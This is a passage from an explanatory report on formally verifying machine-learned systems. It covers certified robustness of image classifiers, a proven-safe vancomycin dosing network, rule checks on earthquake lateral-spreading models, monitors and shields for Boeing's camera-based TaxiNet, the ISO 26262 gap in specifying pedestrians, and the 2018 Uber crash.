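σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.64.

This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. An attacker could reach a distance of 0.64 by changing one value by 64% of its range, or every value by about 1.2%.

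The vote shares are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), the user chooses the probability that the guarantee fails, such as one in a thousand. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the original network, run once on the clean image, could still change its answer.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the label is correct and provably stable. A method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached 44.3% at a distance of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It labeled 85.4% of the unaltered images correctly. On chest X-rays, certified accuracy fell from 61.9% at a distance of 0.5 to 41.4% at a distance of 1.

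Network size is no longer the main obstacle to certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies networks with a billion parameters by limiting how quickly their scores can change as the input changes. But certified accuracy is improving slowly. For ReLU networks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy on two image datasets by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

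### Why a stable label can be wrong

A program that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, since no change to the image can alter its answer. Cullen and colleagues use a classifier of this kind to show that robustness and correctness are separate. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and provably robust, so on ten equally common categories the program would score 10%.

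But that check requires the true labels, which nobody has in ordinary use. A certificate for a new image then gives only a distance within which the label cannot change, and the nearest change might be from a wrong label to the right one. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive a certificate for its false label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information comes from a missing certificate. Even a missing certificate is weak evidence of trouble, because an incomplete method can fail to certify a stable label.

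Labels in test sets can be wrong too. Geng and colleagues show an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that is labelled 7 but could be read as a 1. A robustness proof centred on that image would extend the doubtful label to every image near it.

A more serious problem is that the proofs do not cover the new images people use a classifier for. Geng and colleagues report that the neighbourhoods verifiers can prove around MNIST training images contain none of the test images. Two images of the same digit typically differ by far more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Larger neighbourhoods do not help, because they start to contain adversarial examples. One training image of a 1 has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, closer than a test image of a 1.

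Geng and colleagues therefore tried to derive a specification from the network itself. For each digit, they recorded which neurons were active, and which were inactive, on at least 99% of its training images, and used this pattern as the condition in the proof. They proved that the network labels every input with the pattern for 1 as a 1. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, a large improvement on zero, and no test image of another digit. They call it a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit. But the definition comes from the network under test, and it remains unvalidated because nobody has shown that every image with the pattern looks like a 1 to a person.

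### Small changes that alter the true label

Local robustness also assumes that a small change in pixels does not alter what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph. Measured in pixels, this change is exactly as large as random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible, so a classifier that ignores all changes of that size will fail to detect the pineapple.

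The researchers tested the problem on an MNIST classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the classifier's correct label. A program made 100 altered digits within that limit by moving each one towards the most similar digit of another kind, and one researcher altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits.

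For 88% of the hand-made images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The classifier mostly kept the old label, as the proof implied it would. It matched the people's labels on 63% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the hand-made ones. Robustness seems to have made this kind of error more common. On the automatic alterations that had changed the label people chose, an undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust did so 8% to 27% of the time.

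A limit of 0.4 is very generous, but even a much smaller one is not always harmless. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual limit for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That limit is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and most researchers had taken it to be harmless. The team trained the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, which correctly classified 73.71% of test images under a standard set of attacks. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the classifier had got wrong.

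They judged 727 of those images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the people chose the same new label. A perfectly robust classifier at this limit would have kept the old label on those images, and people would have judged it wrong. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole altered test set. Three colleagues are a small sample, but in a separate calculation from training runs, accuracy levelled off at about the same point.

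Progress towards that ceiling has stalled. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certified networks, still lists 74% as the best measured result. It repeats the estimate that closing the gap by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record-holding network needed. A stronger attack could lower the 74%, which is measured rather than proven.

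Tramèr and colleagues proved that writing a distance measure that matches human judgement is as hard as classifying the images. Suppose that, on some measure, two images of the same thing were always closer than two images of different things. Then anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled image per category and giving each new image the label of the nearest stored one. Defining a "small" change to an image therefore requires the same specification that was missing to begin with, which strongly supports premise 2 in the case of perception.

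### A dosing network with a proof against overdose

The rule is much easier to write when the inputs are medical measurements. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. One clinical study reported kidney damage in 31.7% of patients. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours. They proved that, in a mathematical model of the patient, its doses never push the drug's concentration above a safe limit.

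The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Its training examples came from 50 simulated patients over 24 days, with a rule-based controller choosing the doses. The network therefore learned to imitate an existing dosing rule, although real records could replace the simulated ones. Sirman and colleagues also mention property-driven training, which penalises the network during training for breaking the safety property, but they give no details.

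The patient model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body removes it:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate of absorption, kₑ the rate of removal and V the volume of the container. The peak always comes at the same time after a dose, and its height is proportional to the dose. For a given patient it can therefore be written as K × D, with K a constant. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the dose that the network chooses, the safety property is

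c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

Suppose the ceiling is 20 units and every 100 mg adds 1 unit at the peak. At a concentration of 14, the network may give at most 600 mg.

This property covers a single dose, but it can be extended to any number of doses. The property directly guarantees that the first dose is safe. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, the drug left from earlier doses is already declining when the next one is due. The new dose adds to this declining amount, and the property keeps the total under the ceiling. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, so the guarantee has no time limit. A verifier that simulated the treatment step by step could not give this guarantee, because its approximation errors would accumulate.

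The solver Marabou checks the property of the network for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kg and whose temperature and blood count lie within set limits. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the argument about repeated doses. Both work from a single specification, written in a language called Vehicle and translated for each program. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver or the translation could therefore invalidate the whole proof.

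The theorem also has a gap, because its running total leaves out any drug already in the blood before the network gives its first dose. If a patient starts with some, the true concentration is higher than the total in the proof. This looks easy to fix, since the leftover drug also declines and could be added to the sum as another term.

Validation is a bigger worry. The model describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model's constants must also be right for each patient, and failing kidneys would change how fast the body removes the drug.

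The property also does not require the treatment to work. A network that always gave a negligible dose would satisfy it while leaving the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method and state that it "has not been evaluated", so it is unknown whether it doses well.

### Physical rules and accuracy in earthquake prediction

In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) measured accuracy as well as compliance. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards an open edge such as a river bank. Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The models used groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope and strength of shaking to predict whether the ground would spread.

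The models are sums of decision trees, which ask questions such as "is the shaking below 0.42 g?" and end in a number. They divide the inputs into a finite number of boxes with a constant prediction in each, so a solver can decide exactly whether a rule holds everywhere. Kumar wrote four rules:

- A: if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, do not predict spreading.
- B: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
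- C: if the site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and the shaking is below 0.35 g, do not predict spreading.
- D: the same as C, but only for almost flat ground.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. The solver checked five models, built with two methods, XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBM). "Monotone" means training forced the risk to move only in the physically expected direction for the named inputs.

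| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, monotone in three inputs | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

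The solver found errors that testing missed. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points without finding a violation of rule C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. That violation lay in a strip about 5 metres wide, so it may matter little in practice. Other violations were blatant, such as a point with groundwater 5.65 metres down where the same model gave a 91% probability of spreading.

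Kumar's abstract reports that none of 33 model variants combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance. This is correct, but Kumar examined most of the variants less closely than the wording suggests. Across all 33, Kumar tested only rule B, using 120 sampled profiles in which the shaking increased and everything else stayed fixed. This test is enough to support the claim, because every variant above 80% accuracy broke rule B and one violation disproves compliance. It does not show that the less accurate models complied, and none of the five that the solver checked satisfied all four rules.

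The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. Perhaps the strongest shaking in Christchurch happened to occur on firmer ground. If so, a physically wrong pattern would improve predictions there but mislead engineers elsewhere. The rules are also open to question, because Kumar set the thresholds for this one city and only four training sites meet the conditions of rule C.

Full compliance is easy if accuracy does not matter. A model that never predicts spreading satisfies all four rules and would be right at about 58% of the sites.

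### Enforcing a rule without a proof

Ordinary code could enforce several of these rules. The largest safe dose of vancomycin is (C_safe − c)/K, and a line of code could reduce any larger dose to that amount, whichever network produced it. Kumar mentions but did not test a similar correction, which would change the prediction to "no spreading" wherever rule A, C or D requires it. Adding this correction to the monotone XGBoost model would produce full compliance, since that model already satisfies rule B and would still satisfy it after the correction. Rule B is harder to enforce this way because it compares predictions for different inputs. Local robustness is harder still because the code would need the original version of an altered image.

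Proving a property with a solver and enforcing it in code give the same kind of guarantee. Both rule out one specific failure for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would have tried, but neither covers inputs outside that range. The dosing network cannot cause an overdose in the patient model, and the classifier cannot change its label within ε of the original image. The dose can still be ineffective and the original label can still be wrong, and only accuracy measurements can show how common these errors are.

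As with ACAS Xu, the guarantee does not cover errors in the measurements. If a laboratory reports a concentration of 10 when the true figure is 15, a dose that should raise the concentration to the ceiling of 20 will raise it to 25.

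## An aircraft that taxis by camera: checking the system around the network

The proofs about ACAS Xu and the dosing network assume that the input measurements are correct. TaxiNet is a network that produces such measurements, estimating an aircraft's position from camera images. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Nobody can specify which images show an aircraft "two metres left of the centreline", so the network has no actionable specification. Researchers have therefore tried to verify system-level properties, which concern the behaviour of the whole aircraft. These can be specified, because the aircraft's exact position determines whether it is on the taxiway.

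### What TaxiNet does and what Boeing required

From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (p) and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees (θ). A conventional controller then computes the steering angle. One version uses the formula −0.74p − 0.44θ, so an aircraft 5 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing 10 degrees to the right steers 8.1 degrees to the left.

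Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Some simulated runs started up to 8 metres away, and the researchers relaxed the rule for these, giving the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and requiring it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used two looser limits. The aircraft must never point more than 35 degrees away from the centreline or be more than 8 metres from it, which would put the aircraft off the taxiway. A computer can check any of these rules against a record of the aircraft's movements.

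The network's average error does not show whether the aircraft will obey the rules. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet was wrong by an average of 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. If the errors alternate between left and right, their effects on the steering largely cancel out, but if they all point the same way, the controller will hold the aircraft to one side of the centreline.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

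One approach leaves the network unverified and limits the harm it can do. In the Simplex pattern, a complex controller normally runs the system while a run-time monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects any, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version for taxiing that Collins Aerospace built in a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DO-178C requires evidence that software contains no unintended functions, which nobody can supply for a network. Cofer aims to ensure that unintended behaviour in the network cannot affect the aircraft's safety.

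The fallback is to brake, which a component called the contingency manager controls by issuing one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Under NORMAL, the network's estimates guide the steering. The contingency manager orders SLOW or HALT if the aircraft is too far from the centreline, or would be by the time it stopped.

The prediction is necessary because an aircraft keeps moving while it brakes. Suppose the edge of the taxiway is 10 metres from the centreline, and the aircraft is rolling at 5 metres per second, pointing 20 degrees towards the edge. If it needs 10 metres to stop, it will move 10 × sin 20° = 3.4 metres sideways while braking. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor must trigger braking when the estimate reaches 10 − 3.4 − 1 = 5.6 metres from the centreline.

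At half the speed, the same braking force stops the aircraft in a quarter of the distance, so the monitor could delay the halt until 8.1 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to correct its estimate, and Cofer includes SLOW partly to avoid needless stops on the runway.

The system has three ways to find the aircraft's position without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. This is the preferred estimate.
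- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration, and serves as a backup when both of the others are unavailable.

Engineers used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the software that chooses between these monitors, with a proof of correctness. Rule-based verification therefore applies to the part of the system that decides when to brake.

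Cofer's team tested the arrangement with deliberately bad networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but Cofer gives no failure rate and no count of unnecessary stops.

The programme also tested a real aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes exercises by Boeing with Collins Aerospace, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT. Their combined tools detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the team disturbed or covered the camera's view, the tools stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

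### What the monitor and the fallback need

The monitor also relies on sensors that can fail. An inertial monitor whose acceleration reading is off by only 0.01 metres per second squared will misplace the aircraft by 2 metres after 20 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The computer-vision monitor needs a clear view of the centreline, so fog could disable it at the same time as the network. A proof that the contingency manager follows its rules does not show that the selected monitor's position estimate is correct.

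Taxiing is also an unusually easy case. Like the network, the preferred monitor estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but it uses conventional methods. A monitor can check the edge of a taxiway, as it can Goodloe's mapped boundary. A rule to stop for people on the taxiway would be more like Goodloe's bluebird, because the monitor would need its own way to recognise a person. Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

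A safe fallback may not exist either. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although stopping on a runway creates a hazard for other aircraft. An aircraft close to take-off speed may not have enough runway left to stop, and one in the air cannot stop. For a later project on collision avoidance, Cofer planned to use a conventional avoidance function as the fallback. This option exists only because engineers already know how to build such a function.

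A human pilot is another possible fallback. Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing in a small Cessna at a NASA site in California, and expects pilots to monitor the aircraft and its surroundings constantly, as they do with an autopilot. Tests on an airliner may follow. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Boeing has also worked with Europe's aviation regulator to establish what would be required to approve machine-learned taxiing.

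### From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

A second approach estimates before deployment how often the whole system will fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the camera and the network from their model and replaced them with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error. They divided the taxiway into five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the aircraft's heading into three directions. They then ran the network on the 11,108 images and counted its answers. The results for heading were:

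| True heading | Network answers left | Network answers straight | Network answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network often mistakes an aircraft pointing straight ahead for one pointing left, which makes the controller turn right. It also misses almost half the cases in which the aircraft is pointing right, when the controller needs to turn back left. The researchers suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference between the two sides.

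They combined these percentages with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. A program called PRISM then added up the probabilities of every sequence of events that ends in a failure. The shortest route off the taxiway takes three steps:

1. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.266, the network's errors make the controller turn right, which moves the aircraft right of centre and leaves it pointing right.
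2. With probability 0.199, further errors make the controller continue straight ahead, and the aircraft moves to the far right.
3. With probability 0.172, the same thing happens again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.9%. The corresponding route on the left has a probability below 0.01%. A failure rate of nearly 1% within three steps would be unacceptable for an aircraft, but the model, with only five positions, is too coarse to give a good estimate for Boeing's aircraft. The calculation is more useful for showing developers which errors matter. Here, they should collect more images of aircraft that are right of the centreline or pointing right.

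Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on the network. They looked for patterns of neuron activity that tend to accompany large errors, and had the system take another image whenever such a pattern appeared. About 82% of images passed the check, and the network was more accurate on those. With the new error rates, the probability of the three-step route to the right falls to about 0.4%.

These results depend on treating each image as an independent random draw. If 18% of images fail the check, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the model almost never has to abort. But successive images from a moving aircraft look much alike. Fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next ten, and something on the ground that causes one network error may keep causing them. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*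 (2022) describes a simulated flight in which a runway marking led the aircraft off the runway, and the aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers covered the marking.

A sample can also miss rare errors. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the answer "right", but an error with a true rate of 0.14% would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in a sample that size. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out errors they had never observed. They also could not extend the interval calculation beyond a horizon of four within two hours.

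### Replacing the camera with an image generator

An error table gives a probability of failure. To prove that failure cannot happen, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second network that generates runway images. (This Katz is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that account for other variation, such as which part of a dashed centreline is in view. Joining the generator to the network under test produces a single network that existing verifiers can handle, because it has four inputs instead of one for each pixel.

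The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose in each cell. They then worked out from these angles which cells the aircraft could enter next. A starting cell was safe if no chain of cells led from it off the runway.

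They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere between the runway's edges stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which may not have time to turn back.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and found that even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. This suggests that the generator covers the training images well, but those images did not include other weather or times of day. The network under test was also a small version that takes grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from colour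 camera images of 200 by 360 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the proof feasible.

The guarantee also doesn't cover random noise in the pixels. *SAVER* (2024) tested a version of TaxiNet with heavy noise, with the aircraft starting 5 metres from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it. After 100 metres of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%. Deliberate interference can be worse. *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows an attack on the network's input that makes an aircraft without a safety filter break its limits.

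*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) checks generators by comparing the positions that the network estimates from generated images with those it estimates from real test images. This is a better test than pixel distance, because two images can differ by very few pixels and still produce different steering. The test still requires real images from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

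### Measuring whether the guarantee still applies

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their main assumption is that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues try to measure how far this holds in a new environment. They first use data from the original environment to estimate a range for each error rate, and compute the highest probability of failure that those ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and compute the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges.

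The result is a statement with two probabilities, such as "we are 90% confident that the system is safe in at least 99% of runs". If the new environment differs from the old one, the confidence falls. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an artificial navigation task, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. Engineers still have to collect data in each new environment, so the method cannot warn them about conditions they have not sampled.

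### Shields

A shield checks each action that a controller proposes and blocks those that might break a safety rule. The Simplex pattern switches to a different controller, whereas a shield can keep the original one running and restrict its actions.

A shield for taxiing would be easy to build if the aircraft's position were known exactly. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) handle uncertainty about the position by having the network return a set of plausible positions. They use test images to choose how large the set must be to contain the true position with, say, 95% probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set.

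Sometimes this rules out every action. Suppose the aircraft could be either at the far left pointing left or at the far right pointing right. Going straight is unsafe in both cases, and each turn is unsafe in one of them. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest returning control to a person as a fallback.

The 95% figure is also unreliable once the shield is in use, because blocking actions changes where the aircraft goes and so which images the camera takes. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating a separate range of error rates for each position. Its shield also takes earlier images into account. In one of the paper's examples, the probability that the system is in state 1 rather than state 2 is initially between 40% and 60%. The network then gives an answer that has a 70% to 90% chance of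 occurring in state 1 and a 20% to 40% chance in state 2. Bayes' rule raises the probability of state 1 to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a probability of at least 60%, the shield blocks the action, because the true probability could be as low as 54%.

In tests on four simulated systems, including TaxiNet, shields of this type were safer than earlier ones. A shield based only on which errors were possible, not on how likely they were, could not guarantee safety for TaxiNet. But the new shield's formal guarantee is much weaker than its test results. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for all 20 steps of the taxiing test is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 99% would require each action to be safe with probability 99.95%, and a shield that strict would block many more actions.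 Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that the guarantee can become uninformative even when the system performs safely in tests.

### Choosing what to verify

Engineers can also design a system so that the safety-critical part is small enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends this for systems that contain large general-purpose models. Engineers would prove properties of the simpler components and of the connections between them, and use a Simplex arrangement during operation. A perception component would have to report its uncertainty with each answer, and return "unknown" in conditions it wasn't designed for.

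Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, built robots in which a large model interprets camera images and instructions in ordinary language, then passes a short list of numbers to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also receives direct measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the robot's action. The researchers checked whether the module obeys rules such as "do not move towards a nearby obstacle" for every list of numbers the large model could send. Where a rule holds for every list, no mistake by the large model can make the robot break it.

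The verifier certified large parts of the module's input range, with a small statistical allowance for error, and a shield covered the rest. The shielded robots broke no safety rules in any of the simulated environments, and the shield rarely had to intervene. Certifying most of the range in advance reduces two drawbacks of shields that Corsi and colleagues identify: checking every action takes time, and a safe replacement action may be a poor choice for the task.

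The result assumes that the distance measurements are correct, and it applies only to rules that engineers can express in terms of those measurements. A laser scanner can detect that something is a metre ahead, which is enough to enforce a rule against hitting anything. If a rule required the robot to keep further away from people than from furniture, the safety module would depend on another component to recognise people. Safe-distance rules for self-driving cars depend on perception in the same way.

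## Self-driving cars: no definition of a pedestrian, and evidence from miles driven

A self-driving car has to recognise people among everything its cameras and laser scanners pick up, and nobody has managed to write a complete specification of that task. Developers rely heavily on crash rates as evidence that such cars are safe.

### A gap in the car-software standard

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Like DO-178C, it requires engineers to refine safety goals into requirements and requirements into code, and to check each step against the one before. It grades risk from A to D, with D the highest, whereas in aviation A is the highest.

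Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), argue that this chain breaks when a system has to interpret its surroundings. In one example, a radar system should brake only if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable. To write software requirements for this, engineers would have to state which radar reflections come from vehicles. They cannot list every such reflection, so they collect labelled samples. A drinks can or a gully cover may reflect radar much as a car does and set off the brakes. Because the samples don't specify how to classify any other reflection, Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that conventional verification becomes "largely ineffective" with respect to the safety goals.

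A system with a complete specification can still fail. Airbag engineers refine "open in an accident" into "open when the acceleration passes a threshold", which is easy to test. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole jolted a car hard enough to open the airbag, which led to an accident. The software met its specification, but acceleration was an imperfect sign of an accident.

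The pedestrian became the standard example a few years later. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that recognising pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly, and that people also need examples. If that is right, engineers may have no alternative to machine learning for this task. They also found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to learned components. Some of these losses are trivial, such as a rule against reusing variable names, which has no meaning for a neural network.

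In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) separate two causes of the problem: the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained network. For each cause, they calculate the share of the standard's methods that engineers could still use, weighting strongly recommended methods more heavily.

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
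|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The ACAS Xu networks are roughly in the second situation, because engineers can test them against written rules but cannot review them line by line. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no specification and cannot be reviewed line by line, so it should do worse than either row. Readability would help even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like and a reviewer could spot bad logic.

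### Trying to write the definition

Salay and Czarnecki first describe a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. This excludes someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, and someone whose head is behind a sign. They offer the description only as a sufficient condition, meaning that anything that fits it is very likely a pedestrian, but a mannequin in a shop window also fits.

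A second attempt could leave out body parts and define a pedestrian as any person on or near the road who is not in or on a vehicle. It is unclear whether this includes someone standing on an electric scooter, who has the outline of a pedestrian but may be travelling at 15 miles per hour. A committee could make the definition clearer by deciding whether scooter riders count.

Such a decision would not help with a person in a dinosaur costume. The person is plainly a pedestrian under the second definition, but the camera image shows no human face, arms or legs. Someone bending behind a pram may appear as a hood and a pair of shoes, and the pram may hold a second person whom the camera cannot see. The definition works for human readers because they already know what a person is, but it gives a computer no way to decide which grids of pixels show one.

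Formal logic does not solve this either. Salay and Czarnecki translate their first definition into a formula with terms such as Leg(l), Torso(t) and Head(h). To check the formula against an image, a computer would need definitions of a leg, a torso and a head, which are as hard to write as the definition of a pedestrian.

Partial rules are more practical. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall, while the 2017 paper used 9 feet. The higher limit is safer because the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, measured 8 feet 11 inches. A performer on stilts could still exceed both limits. As a fallback, a car could treat any object that its detector identifies as a pedestrian with low confidence as one, unless the object is too tall. This would make the car cautious around many litter bins, so Salay and Czarnecki would not apply the rule to everything.

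Engineers could instead require the car to avoid all objects, whatever they are. Salay and Czarnecki think this stronger requirement may be possible to specify, and so to implement in ordinary code. But avoiding a moving object means predicting where it will go, and people are less predictable than objects that only roll or fall. How the car labels an object therefore still matters, as it did in a fatal crash in 2018.

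### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

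| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
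| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

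The unstable labels were probably a learned failure. The NTSB does not describe how Uber built the classifier, but developers normally train such components on examples. Several other causes were design rules, which people had chosen:

- When an object's label changes, ignore its earlier positions.
- Treat an object labelled "other" as stationary.
- Assign no goal, such as crossing the road, to a pedestrian who is away from a crosswalk.
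- In an emergency, suppress braking for one second.
- If the permitted braking cannot prevent a collision, do not brake hard merely to make it less severe.

Under the first rule, each new label made Herzberg a new object with no history, so the software could not use her earlier positions to work out that she was walking across the road and predict her path. The third rule, on crosswalks, has attracted the most attention, but it does not explain the crash without the changing labels. The NTSB states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, but also that the software could predict a path across the road from a person's measured movement, provided that it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

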